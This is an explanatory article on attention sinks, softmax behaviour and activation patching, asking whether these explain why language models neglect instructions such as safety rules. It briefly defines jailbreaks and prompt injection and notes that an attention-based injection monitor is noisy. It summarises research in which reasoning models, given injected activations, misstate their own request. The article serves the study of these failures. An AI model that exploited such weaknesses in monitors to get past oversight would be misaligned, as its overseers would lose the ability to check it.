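# Attention sinks, softmax saturation and massive activations: do they explain why language models ignore parts of their input?

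## How does a transformer use earlier text, and what counts as ignoring it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, neural networks that use earlier text through an operation called attention. They sometimes answer as if part of the input were missing: a safety rule from the start of a conversation, a condition in the user's request, or the harmful half of a question they would normally refuse. Researchers have proposed several internal causes. Many attention heads, the units that carry information from one word to another, put most of their attention on a token with no particular meaning (an attention sink). A few internal values grow far larger than the rest (massive activations). Attention can concentrate on one token so strongly that small changes no longer shift it (saturation), or spread so thinly over a long input that each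 instruction gets very little (dilution).

"Ignored" can mean at least three things, and whether attention sinks, softmax saturation or massive activations explain a forgotten instruction depends partly on which meaning we use. Telling these meanings apart requires some knowledge of what the network computes. Nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, because outsiders cannot inspect the internals of closed models.

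### From a conversation to a row of vectors

A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A chat application joins the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens using a chat template, a fixed format in which special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. The system prompt usually comes first. It contains the deployer's instructions, which often include safety rules. It is followed by the user's messages, the model's replies, and any web pages, emails or files the application has fetched.

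A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model should only read, such as a web page or an email. In both cases, the model receives the attacker's text in the same sequence of tokens as all the other text.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe what happens next in the Llama family, whose design has strongly influenced Qwen and Mistral. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, so the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B make 64 blocks, and every block adds its result to the vector already there:

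$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\text{RMSNorm}(h))$$

Here *h* is the vector at one position and *F* is the block's computation, which in an attention block also uses the vectors at earlier positions. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because blocks only add to it, whatever an early layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. RMSNorm, the normalisation step, rescales a copy of the vector to a fixed length before the block receives it, so the block responds to the vector's direction and not its size.

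A feed-forward block works on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so any effect a system prompt has on an answer passes through attention.

### What one attention head computes

An attention block contains many heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's normalised vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query of the current token and the key of an earlier one together determine how much attention the earlier token gets. The value is what the head then copies from it. For the token at position *i* and an earlier token at position *j*:

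$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{n \le i} e^{s_{in}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j)$$

The attention score *s* is the dot product of the query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension *d*. Softmax, the middle formula, turns the scores into attention weights *α*, which are positive and sum to one. The head's output *o* is the sum of the transformed value vectors *f(x)*, weighted by *α*. Each *f(x)* is a value vector that another learned matrix has mapped back to the size of the residual stream.

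The sums stop at position *i* because of the causal mask, which adds minus infinity to the score of every later token. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the result for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the input starts with a system prompt, the vectors of every later token can depend on it, but the system prompt's own vectors cannot depend on the user's message that follows.

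Suppose a head computes scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, A, B and C. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If A's score rises, B and C lose weight even if their own scores stay the same. Since an exponential is never zero, an ordinary softmax head cannot strictly ignore any earlier token and can only give it very little weight.

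The outputs of all the heads go into the residual stream, which the next block then processes. After the last block, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

### Ignored as a low attention weight

In the simplest interpretation, a model ignores a token when its attention heads give that token low attention weights. These weights are easy to collect because one run of the model produces all of them, and security tools still use them. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor for prompt injection, averages the weights between an agent's action and each token of its context across all heads and layers, and uses the average as a measure of the token's importance. According to the paper, this measure is noisy because some tokens of a malicious instruction get low weights, while attention sinks get very high weights regardless of their meaning.

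The opposite error also occurs. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a small transformer trained on a number theory problem, where each input position corresponds to a whole number. Position 11 received some of the heaviest attention in the model but was not among the ten positions with the largest causal effect on the output. The position with the largest effect, 31, received almost no attention.

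Depth makes attention weights even harder to interpret, because each weight describes one step in one layer, while information can travel from an early token to the answer through any tokens in between. Jin, Dong and Li (2026) count these routes in *RIFT*. A 28-layer model has 28 routes from the token just before the answer and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. Two popular tools, attention rollout and attention flow, combine all these routes into one score per token. In three Qwen3 models and one Llama 3.2 model, Jin and colleagues compared such scores with how much the model's preference for the right answer changed when they replaced a token with another of the same kind, such as one letter with another. Attention flow measured position in the Qwen3 models, ranking the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts.

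However, attention weights do hold information about influence. In the same test, a score built from the single strongest route correlated with the replacement effects at 0.52 to 0.68, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. That is respectable, given that two different random replacements of the same token agreed with each other at only 0.59 to 0.71. But extracting this information takes some care, and a plain heat map is a poor way to do it.

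This argument predates today's chat models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied recurrent networks, an earlier design that processes words in order, with a single attention layer added on top. They found that attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed a second set that highlighted "was" instead, and the predicted sentiment stayed the same.

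Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the rest. They argued that the network had learned its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing them by hand, one review at a time, did not produce a model that would generate the new weights itself. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. Their results varied by task. On one news-classification task, a model with its attention frozen to equal weights scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention, so that task could hardly show whether attention explains anything. But when the task was detecting diabetes in hospital records, the learned weights helped even after being transplanted into a much simpler model, which scored 0.753 with them and 0.404 with equal weights.

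Neither side won outright. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone who wanted to rank input words by importance should use attention when other methods existed for that purpose. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of the field, the dispute helped move researchers from observing attention heads to intervening on them. The warning about heat maps still applies to modern transformers, but the numbers from 2019 don't, because they came from recurrent networks with one attention layer and a modern transformer has dozens.

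### Ignored as a small contribution

A head's output depends on both the attention weights and the vectors they multiply. A token can take most of the weight and still add almost nothing if its transformed value vector is short. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖*α f(x)*‖, which researchers call the norm-based contribution.

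Kobayashi and colleagues tried it on BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had been puzzled that BERT often gives very large weights to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator generally contributed little despite these weights. Weight and vector length were negatively correlated for separators (−0.69) and almost uncorrelated for ordinary tokens (−0.06).

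A vector's length doesn't capture its direction, and vectors that point in opposite directions cancel. For example, if the three tokens in the earlier example have transformed values along a single line of 0.1 for A, 2 for B and −1 for C, the head's output is about 0.47.

| Token | Attention weight | Transformed value | Norm-based contribution | Signed share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 14% |
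| B | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 | 105% |
| C | 0.09 | −1 | 0.09 | −19% |

Token A has by far the largest attention weight and supplies a seventh of the output. Token C's norm-based contribution is slightly larger than A's, but it subtracts from the output.

The last column follows Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, who project each weighted vector onto the direction of the final output. In Llama-3.1-8B, on educational web pages, the first token of the text received 0.708 of the attention on average but accounted for 0.142 of the output. To test the measures, they ranked tokens by attention weight, by norm-based contribution and by the absolute size of their own signed measure. They then deleted the top or bottom tokens by setting their value vectors to zero, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. In all four models, the signed measure was best at separating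 the tokens that mattered from those that did not, followed by norms and then attention weights. They kept sinks out of the main deletion test because deleting a sink does damage of its own and would have made attention weights look even worse.

Contribution is also an incomplete measure. It covers the output of only one head or layer, and a later layer may cancel what an earlier one added. It also gives only the amount that a position contributes. By the middle of the network, earlier layers have added a lot of other information to the vector at a word's position, so a large contribution from that position may not come from the word itself.

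### Ignored as no effect on the answer

Someone who writes a safety rule cares whether it changed the model's answer. That is a causal question, so answering it requires changing something and running the model again. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest test, which is to delete a token and see whether the probability of the answer changes. If it doesn't, the test implies that the token had no influence. That conclusion can be wrong when the input is redundant. If a system prompt gives the same rule twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, even though the model relies on the rule.

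An attention knockout can show where in the network the information went, which deletion cannot. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". They set the mask entry between two chosen positions to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for future tokens, in every head of several neighbouring layers. The later position then can't take anything directly from the earlier one in those layers. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, cutting the final position off from the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Cutting it off from the other words lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. This order suggests that the final position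 first receives information about what is being asked and then receives the fact from the subject.

Researchers still use the method in much the same form. *Back to the Question* (2026), which applies it to models that take images as well as text, notes that a knockout leaves the parameters and all other attention connections unchanged. But the weights on those connections rise, because they must still sum to one. In the three-token example, blocking A raises B's weight from 0.24 to 0.73 and C's from 0.09 to 0.27. The output rises from 0.47 to 1.19, although A had contributed only 0.07 of the original 0.47. A knockout therefore measures the combined effect of removing a token's content and increasing the other tokens' weights, and the second effect can be much larger.

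That is one reason to want controls. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a knockout study of how models connect options with their names and descriptions, gives a more general reason, which is that the intervention changes the computation but not the input. It recommends also blocking other kinds of connection in the same layers and checking that the result is different. A knockout can also give a negative result because the information passed through a third position or moved in a layer outside the blocked window.

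Activation patching replaces a model's internal values instead of cutting connections. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites a chosen part with the saved values, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. If it does, that part carries information about the landmark. The test doesn't show whether the part also carries information about features the two prompts share, such as their language.

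Copying activations from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying them in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one leaves the answer intact, which can be mistaken for evidence that the head did nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in real models that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, and cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) adds that the results can change with the corruption method and the metric. Some corruptions also seem to push the model into states that ordinary text would not produce.

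Finding that an intervention has an effect is therefore better evidence than finding that it has none. A claim that a model ignored an instruction usually rests on the weaker evidence, a finding of no effect.

### A high weight and no effect

A model can ignore text in one of these three senses but not in another. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) produced a case in which a model's attention stayed on the true request while its answer followed a false one.

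Ou studied six open-weight reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer: four distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (7 to 32 billion parameters), plus QwQ-32B and Nemotron-7B. Ou first gave the model a request, such as one for a haiku about a quark. To get a vector for that request, Ou averaged the residual stream over the last few positions of the prompt and subtracted a component common to prompts in general. Ou then gave the model a different prompt, for a haiku about a cellphone, and added the quark vector to the residual stream at its last positions, in a chosen band of layers. Ou did not change the text of the prompt, and stopped the intervention before the model began to write.

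When Ou had the models quote their request back, they gave the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In the four models that produced clean final poems, 99% of the poems were about the injected topic. A vector for the wrong concept did not have this effect. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation, the average probability of words for the injected concept was 0.84 with the matching vector and 0.05 with a mismatched one.

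To test the role of attention, Ou placed the true topic earlier in the prompt, outside the injected positions. In the same 7-billion-parameter model, attention to the true topic rose to between 2.0 and 3.4 times the normal level. Ou then blocked that attention from every later position, in this model and in the 14-billion-parameter one. Without an injection, blocking removed the true topic from every poem, but with the injection, every poem was still about the injected topic. As a control, Ou blocked randomly chosen tokens with the same total attention weight in normal runs, and the poems kept their topic. This control addresses the reshuffling problem described above.

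The same experiments show how a knockout can mislead. When Ou blocked the true topic only from the last few positions of a normal prompt, the 7-billion-parameter model lost the topic 92% of the time and the 14-billion-parameter model only 25%. The larger model may gather the topic at earlier positions, or other components may make up for the loss, but Ou doesn't resolve this.

Another test used a task for which researchers already know the responsible heads. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the end. Ou injected a vector from the same sentence with "Alice" in place of "Mary". The heads still attended to "Mary", at 100 to 120% of their normal strength, but wrote "Alice" into the residual stream. In the two Qwen distillations, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, "Alice" or its equivalent became the most likely next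 word in five or six cases out of six. The effect on the output was weaker in the Llama distillation. A random injection of the same size, used as a control, made the heads write neither name.

Ou thinks the heads kept copying as usual, but the injection had replaced the content at the positions they copied from. An attention map would have looked normal. A norm-based contribution might have looked normal too, since it measures how much a position adds but not which name.

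The result shows that a model can attend to a token and still not use it, but it doesn't measure how often that happens without interference. Ou had to write directly into the models' activations, which no ordinary user or web page can do, and the test with names used only a handful of cases per model. The experiment is still a good reason to ask, when someone reports that attention to a system prompt or a harmful request went up or down, what happened to the model's answer when they blocked that attention.

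## What are attention sinks, and why do models form them?

In most attention heads of a modern language model, the main attention sink is the first token of the input, whatever that token is. In many models the first token is the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which carries no information about the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) surveys the literature on sinks.

Attention sinks are an obvious possible cause when a model ignores an instruction, because the rest of the text gets only the attention that the first token leaves. But sinks reduce the attention to all of that text, and it is not clear why one instruction would lose more than another. To find out, we need to know what sinks do for the model and exactly how they change the other attention weights.

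### How dropping a few tokens ruined a model

While a model generates text, the software running it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the conversation until it fills the memory. A simple remedy is window attention, which keeps only the keys and values of the most recent tokens.

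Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that window attention, which caches only the most recent tokens, fails badly. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

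The first four tokens of a book can hardly help predict a sentence 50,000 tokens later. Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks and still got a perplexity of 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered much more than their meaning. Attention maps suggested that this was because every head in Llama-2-7B, beyond the bottom two layers, attended heavily to the first token. Dropping that token removes most of the sum that softmax divides by, so the weights of the remaining tokens rise far above their usual values.

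StreamingLLM, the method Xiao and colleagues built on this finding, permanently keeps the first four tokens, along with a sliding window of recent ones. It numbers tokens by their position in the cache, not in the original text. With it, Llama-2, MPT, Falcon and Pythia models kept a stable perplexity over 4 million tokens. Llama-2-70B-Chat, given a continuous stream of school science questions, answered 91.4% of the easier set correctly, compared with 0.1% with window attention and 91.3% when it saw each question separately. Some models depend less on their first tokens, such as Falcon-7B, whose perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9 without them.

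StreamingLLM does not give a model a longer memory, as Xiao and colleagues point out. It discards everything between the first four tokens and the window of recent tokens. If an application used the method as described, a long conversation would eventually lose all but the first few tokens of its system prompt. The model would then ignore the safety rules in that prompt because the software had deleted them, not because of the attention sink.

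### How common sinks are, and when they appear

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the average weight that the first token receives from all positions is above 0.3. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same measure to the Llama 3.1 family with a much stricter threshold of 0.8.

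| Model | Average weight required | Share of heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.3 | 77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 | 92% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.3 | 97% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78% |

The table shows shares of heads, not shares of attention, and its two halves are not comparable because they use different thresholds. Even by the stricter threshold, more than three quarters of the heads in the largest model put an average of at least 80% of their attention on the first token.

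The choice of text has little effect on whether sinks form. When Gu and colleagues fed Llama 3 8B random tokens, 91% of its heads still had a sink. However, an input that repeated a single token reduced the figure to zero in the Llama and Mistral models. Gu and colleagues proved that, with the position encodings these models use, identical tokens from the start of an input get identical internal vectors, so all of them become sinks and share the attention. GPT2-XL adds a different learned vector at each position, and 62% of its heads still had a sink when the input repeated a single token.

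Gu and colleagues also trained small Llama-style models, of about 60 million parameters, to see when sinks appear. In a run of 20,000 steps, sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew stronger. They were weaker with a low learning rate and absent with too little training data. When the same token always came second or third in the training sequences, the sink moved to that position.

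Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions hardly changes how common sinks are. Llama 3 8B has a sink in 99.0% of its heads before fine-tuning and in 98.9% after it. Sinks therefore form during pretraining and are not a by-product of teaching a model to chat or refuse.

### Sinks in the middle of a text

In some models, full stops and line breaks act as sinks as well as the first token. They usually behave like the first token, becoming sinks in the same early layer and remaining so through the network. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of sink. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model working on competition mathematics, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 looked ordinary until layer 22, where a feed-forward block turned their vectors almost exactly in the direction of the BOS token's vector. They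 then began to collect attention.

Such secondary sinks draw less attention than the first token and last for 2 to 22 layers. They can occur anywhere in the input, typically on tokens with little meaning, and they appear around the depth where the first token draws the least attention. Wong and colleagues searched 11 model families and found them in the Qwen2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ models, but not in CodeLlama and several others. The sinks were faint or absent in small base models and became prominent after further training on mathematics. A secondary sink could in principle fall inside a system prompt or a user's request, but Wong and colleagues leave open how this would affect the generated text.

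### Weights that must sum to one

Xiao and colleagues proposed the simplest explanation. An attention head that responds to one kind of information, such as the subject of a verb, often has nothing relevant to attend to, but softmax still makes its attention weights sum to one. During training, the model learns to put this unneeded attention on a token where it does no harm. The first token is the easiest choice because every later token can attend to it.

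If this is right, removing the constraint should remove the sinks. Gu and colleagues trained a model whose heads pass each score through a sigmoid, a function that maps it to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to 0.4%, and the model predicted text about as well as before. When they kept the sigmoid but rescaled its outputs to sum to one, sinks returned in 30% of heads. At a billion parameters, the version without rescaling again had almost no sinks (2.5% of heads against 45%), though its prediction error (loss) was slightly higher, at 3.10 against 3.07.

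Another experiment by Gu and colleagues shows that the models put their spare attention wherever it affects the output least. They gave every head an extra key that belonged to no token and paired it with a value of zero, so attention to it added nothing to the output. The first token was no longer a sink at all, and the extra key was one in 73% of heads. They then fixed the value at larger and larger sizes, so that attending to the extra key did change the output. At the largest size, the extra key was a sink in only 1.5% of heads, and the first token was a sink again in 26%.

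In an ordinary model, the first token has these properties. In Llama 3 8B, its key vector is short but points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which gives it high scores. Its value vector is much shorter than the other tokens' values. The first token also has massive activations, which researchers often name as the source of sinks.

### Heads that switch off

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) examines what a head with a sink is doing, starting with a task small enough to analyse completely. The task uses sequences of characters in which each character is usually chosen with fixed probabilities that depend on the one before. But after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "he" is followed by "h".

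In a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the head learned to copy characters and the feed-forward block learned to make ordinary predictions. When Guo and colleagues disabled the head, copying failed but ordinary prediction was unaffected. When they disabled the feed-forward block, ordinary prediction fell almost to chance, but copying remained far better than chance. At trigger characters, where the model had to copy, the head attended to the character to be copied. At all other characters the head wasn't needed, and it attended to the start token, whose value vector was tiny. Guo and colleagues call the head active in the first case and dormant in the second.

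Guo and colleagues found the same behaviour in a real model, Llama 2 7B. Head 25 in layer 16 spreads its attention over the text when the input is computer code from GitHub, but puts almost all of it on the first token when the input is from Wikipedia. Setting the head's output to zero made the model much worse at predicting code but made little difference on Wikipedia. They chose this head because it is easy to interpret when it attends to the text and when it doesn't. They report that many other heads depend on context in a similar way, though the conditions may be subtler.

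Guo and colleagues also explain why the pattern becomes so extreme. Suppose a head has nothing useful to add at most positions, and the values of ordinary tokens would make the prediction worse. Training then moves attention towards the token with the shortest value vector. As that token gains attention, its value vector does more harm to the prediction, so training shortens the vector further, which attracts still more attention. In a simplified version of their toy model, they proved that the sink's score keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. In saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, whose training history is public, the sinks' scores rose and their value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

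### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues think that switching off a head benefits the whole network because it limits what they call over-mixing. If a deep network averages too much over earlier tokens, the vectors of different tokens become more and more alike, and the network loses the distinctions between words. A head that attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero does almost no mixing.

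They express the idea as a limit on how strongly a small change to token *i* at the input can affect the vector at position *j* after *L* layers:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}} \bar\alpha^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar\alpha^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar\alpha^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

The sum runs over every route from *i* to *j* through the layers. Each factor *ᾱ* is the attention along one step of the route, added up over the heads, plus a term for the residual connection. *C* is a constant for the network. Attention to the first token makes the other factors smaller, so a change in one word spreads less. The derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model changing a word changes them too.

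Barbero and colleagues tested this in Gemma 7B by changing a single word, for instance "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the change spread through the model's vectors. It spread much further when they removed the BOS token. The result fits the theory, but removing BOS may also break the model. In small models they trained with BOS always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, far more than any other change they tried. The extra spreading could have caused such damage or resulted from it.

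The theory also predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts and in larger models. To test the first prediction, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces had almost no sinks, and those trained on longer pieces had more. This is good evidence for the prediction, because only the length changed. For the second prediction, they rely on the Llama 3.1 figures in the table, where the share of heads with a sink rises with model size from 46% to 78%. The evidence here is mixed, because Gu and colleagues compared sizes within five other families and found that larger models had more sinks only in Pythia.

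If Barbero and colleagues are right, sinks are useful because they make a model less sensitive to individual tokens. This damping would apply to all tokens, including those in a safety rule, but the theory gives no reason to expect it to affect the rule more than other text.

### A task that softmax cannot do without a sink

These experiments show that models form sinks and benefit from them, but not that sinks are necessary. Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax transformers need them for one kind of task.

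The task is an idealised version of a head that switches on and off. An input is a sequence of at least four vectors. The first is a BOS token, which is always the same. One of the others, at a random position *j*, is the trigger. Each vector has three coordinates that mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary, and at least two more that hold its content. For every token except BOS, the content is random, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far, leaving out BOS:

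$$y^{(j)} = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)}$$

At every other position it must output zero. Ran-Milo scores a model by its largest error at any position in any possible input.

The main theorem concerns a model that consists of a single softmax attention head. If the model's worst error is small enough, the head must give BOS a weight arbitrarily close to 1 at every position other than the trigger, in all but an arbitrarily small share of inputs. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the head gives an ordinary token noticeable weight at a position where the output must be zero. Since the token's content is random, the head can keep the output near zero only by mapping many such tokens to values near zero. But this erases the content that the head must average at the trigger, so two inputs that differ only in that content would get nearly the same output there, although the correct answers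 differ.

Ran-Milo also proved that a head using ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros and does not make the weights sum to one, can solve the task perfectly without attending to BOS. In experiments on the task, softmax models developed strong sinks and ReLU models developed none.

The theorem supports weaker conclusions about full language models. For networks with several layers, Ran-Milo proved only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions. In a trained network with four layers of four heads, one head gave BOS almost no attention. The theorem also assumes that the correct output is exactly zero, whereas a head in a language model may be able to add a little noise without much harm, and later layers can cancel some of it. BOS is also the only token in the task with fixed content, so it is the only one the head can safely attend to.

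But real heads do resemble the idealised one. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. Among the tokens they plotted, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS the shortest. For a head like this, the theorem gives good reason to expect that penalising attention to BOS during training would either damage the head or create a sink elsewhere.

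### Many circuits for the same behaviour

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, produces the high score at the first position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with a few very large coordinates. In later layers, the key at position 1 carries this signal, which lines up with the query bias, a constant that each head adds to every query. This gives the first position a large bonus in its attention score, and the bonus is the same whichever token is attending.

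To confirm this, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed one part at a time and measured the average attention to position 1 on 300 pieces of prose, mathematics and code.

| Change to GPT-2 | Average attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the first token's content, keep its position | 0.561 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
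| Disable the parts of the keys that read the three largest coordinates | 0.367 |
| Disable three random parts of the same kind | 0.563 |

The evidence for this circuit is convincing in GPT-2, but the circuit cannot explain sinks in general, because many models with strong sinks have no query biases. Other researchers have found sinks in transformers without position encodings and in transformers without feed-forward blocks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks arise from different components in different architectures. A fix that targets one component may therefore work in some models but not others.

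This rules out a universal circuit, but sinks could still form for a common reason. Ran-Milo and colleagues suspect that they do, since training produces the same behaviour with whatever components are available, but their study does not test what that reason is. The explanations above are compatible, and the best supported is that softmax gives a head no other way to do nothing. Sinks plausibly also protect against over-mixing, but this benefit is harder to separate from the general damage that removing a sink causes.

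### What a sink does to the other tokens

The effect on the rest of the text follows from the softmax formula. Take one head at one position. Let *e<sub>j</sub>* be the exponential of token *j*'s score, *T* the sum of these exponentials over all tokens except the sink, and *E* the exponential of the sink's score. Without the sink, token *j* would have the weight *p<sub>j</sub>* = *e<sub>j</sub>* / *T*. With the sink, which takes the weight *s* = *E* / (*T* + *E*), it has

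$$\alpha_j = \frac{e_j}{T+E} = \frac{e_j}{T}\cdot\frac{T}{T+E} = p_j\,(1-s)$$

The sink multiplies every other weight by the same factor, 1 − *s*. The ratio between any two of them stays as it was.

The earlier example had three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. If we add a sink with a score of 6, the exponential of its score is about 403, while the exponentials of the other three scores add up to about 11.1.

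| Token | Score | Weight without sink | Weight with sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 6 | – | 0.973 |
| A | 2 | 0.665 | 0.0178 |
| B | 1 | 0.245 | 0.0066 |
| C | 0 | 0.090 | 0.0024 |

Token A has 2.7 times the weight of B in both columns. If the sink's value is zero, the sink only scales down the head's output, from 0.47 to about 0.012. Dropping the sink would multiply the other weights by 37, the kind of jump that ruined Llama-2's performance under window attention.

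*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives the same factor and treats it as a hidden gate on each head. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the equivalence is exact for some newer models, which have a learned sink score in place of a sink token. With an ordinary first token, the equivalence is approximate because the token's value is small but not zero, as Cunningham and Cirone's measurements suggest. However, the first token cannot receive information from later tokens, so if it is always BOS, its value is the same in every conversation and cannot carry a preference for one instruction over another.

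Suppose A is a safety rule and B is a user's request to break it. A sink in this head reduces the attention on both by 97%, so it cannot by itself increase the attention on the request relative to the rule.

### What would have to vary for one instruction to lose

A sink could still contribute to selective neglect if it were stronger in some heads than in others. For example, suppose one head gives 90% of its non-sink attention to the rule and 10% to the request, and another does the reverse. If the sink has a weight of 0.5 in both heads, the rule and the request each get a total weight of 0.5 across the two heads. If the sink's weight rises to 0.95 in the first head and falls to 0.2 in the second, the rule gets 0.125 and the request 0.725. Each head still divides its non-sink attention in the same proportions, but the request now gets almost six times as much total weight as the rule.

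A head's attention to the sink could also vary between positions. The head might attend to the rule while the model processes the user's message, then be dormant while the model writes the answer. The effect on the answer depends on whether earlier positions have already picked up the rule and can pass it on.

Sinks vary with the input. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 that is active on code and dormant on prose. Sun and colleagues gave each head an explicit gate, and sinks disappeared when the gate was computed from the current token but not when it was constant. They conclude that sinks act as a gate that depends on the input. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that the layer where the first token becomes a sink can also depend on the prompt. In a Qwen3 model, it was layer 3 for 10 prompts and layer 7 for 40.

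What opens and closes the gate? We can write its setting as

$$1 - s = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,b-\ell}}$$

where *b* is the sink's score and *ℓ* is the logarithm of *T*, a measure of how well the text as a whole matches the query. The gate closes if *b* rises or *ℓ* falls. There is some evidence that *b* is the steadier of the two. When Guo and colleagues ended a short phrase with 128 different tokens in OLMo, the scores these tokens gave the sinks varied far less than the scores they gave other words. The bonus in GPT-2 is also the same for every query. If this holds generally, the sink's score is close to a fixed threshold, and a head becomes dormant because nothing in the text matches its query well.

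A strong match can overcome the threshold. If the score of A, the safety rule, rises from 2 to 8 and the sink's score stays at 6, A gets a weight of 0.88 and the sink gets 0.12. So when a head attends to the sink and not to the rule, the problem may be the rule's low score, and the sink's high weight may only be a result. To show that the sink itself is at fault, a researcher would need evidence that the heads carrying the rule became more dormant than those carrying the request, that the sink's score caused this rather than the rule's, and that restoring the dormant heads' output made the model follow the rule.

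## What are massive activations, and do sinks depend on them?

In the middle layers, the first token's massive activations are thousands of times larger than a typical number in its vector. Besides causing attention sinks, they could make a model overlook part of its input more directly, because the other numbers in the vector become negligible by comparison. If a token that carried part of an instruction had massive activations, that part might be lost.

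### Four numbers out of 40,000

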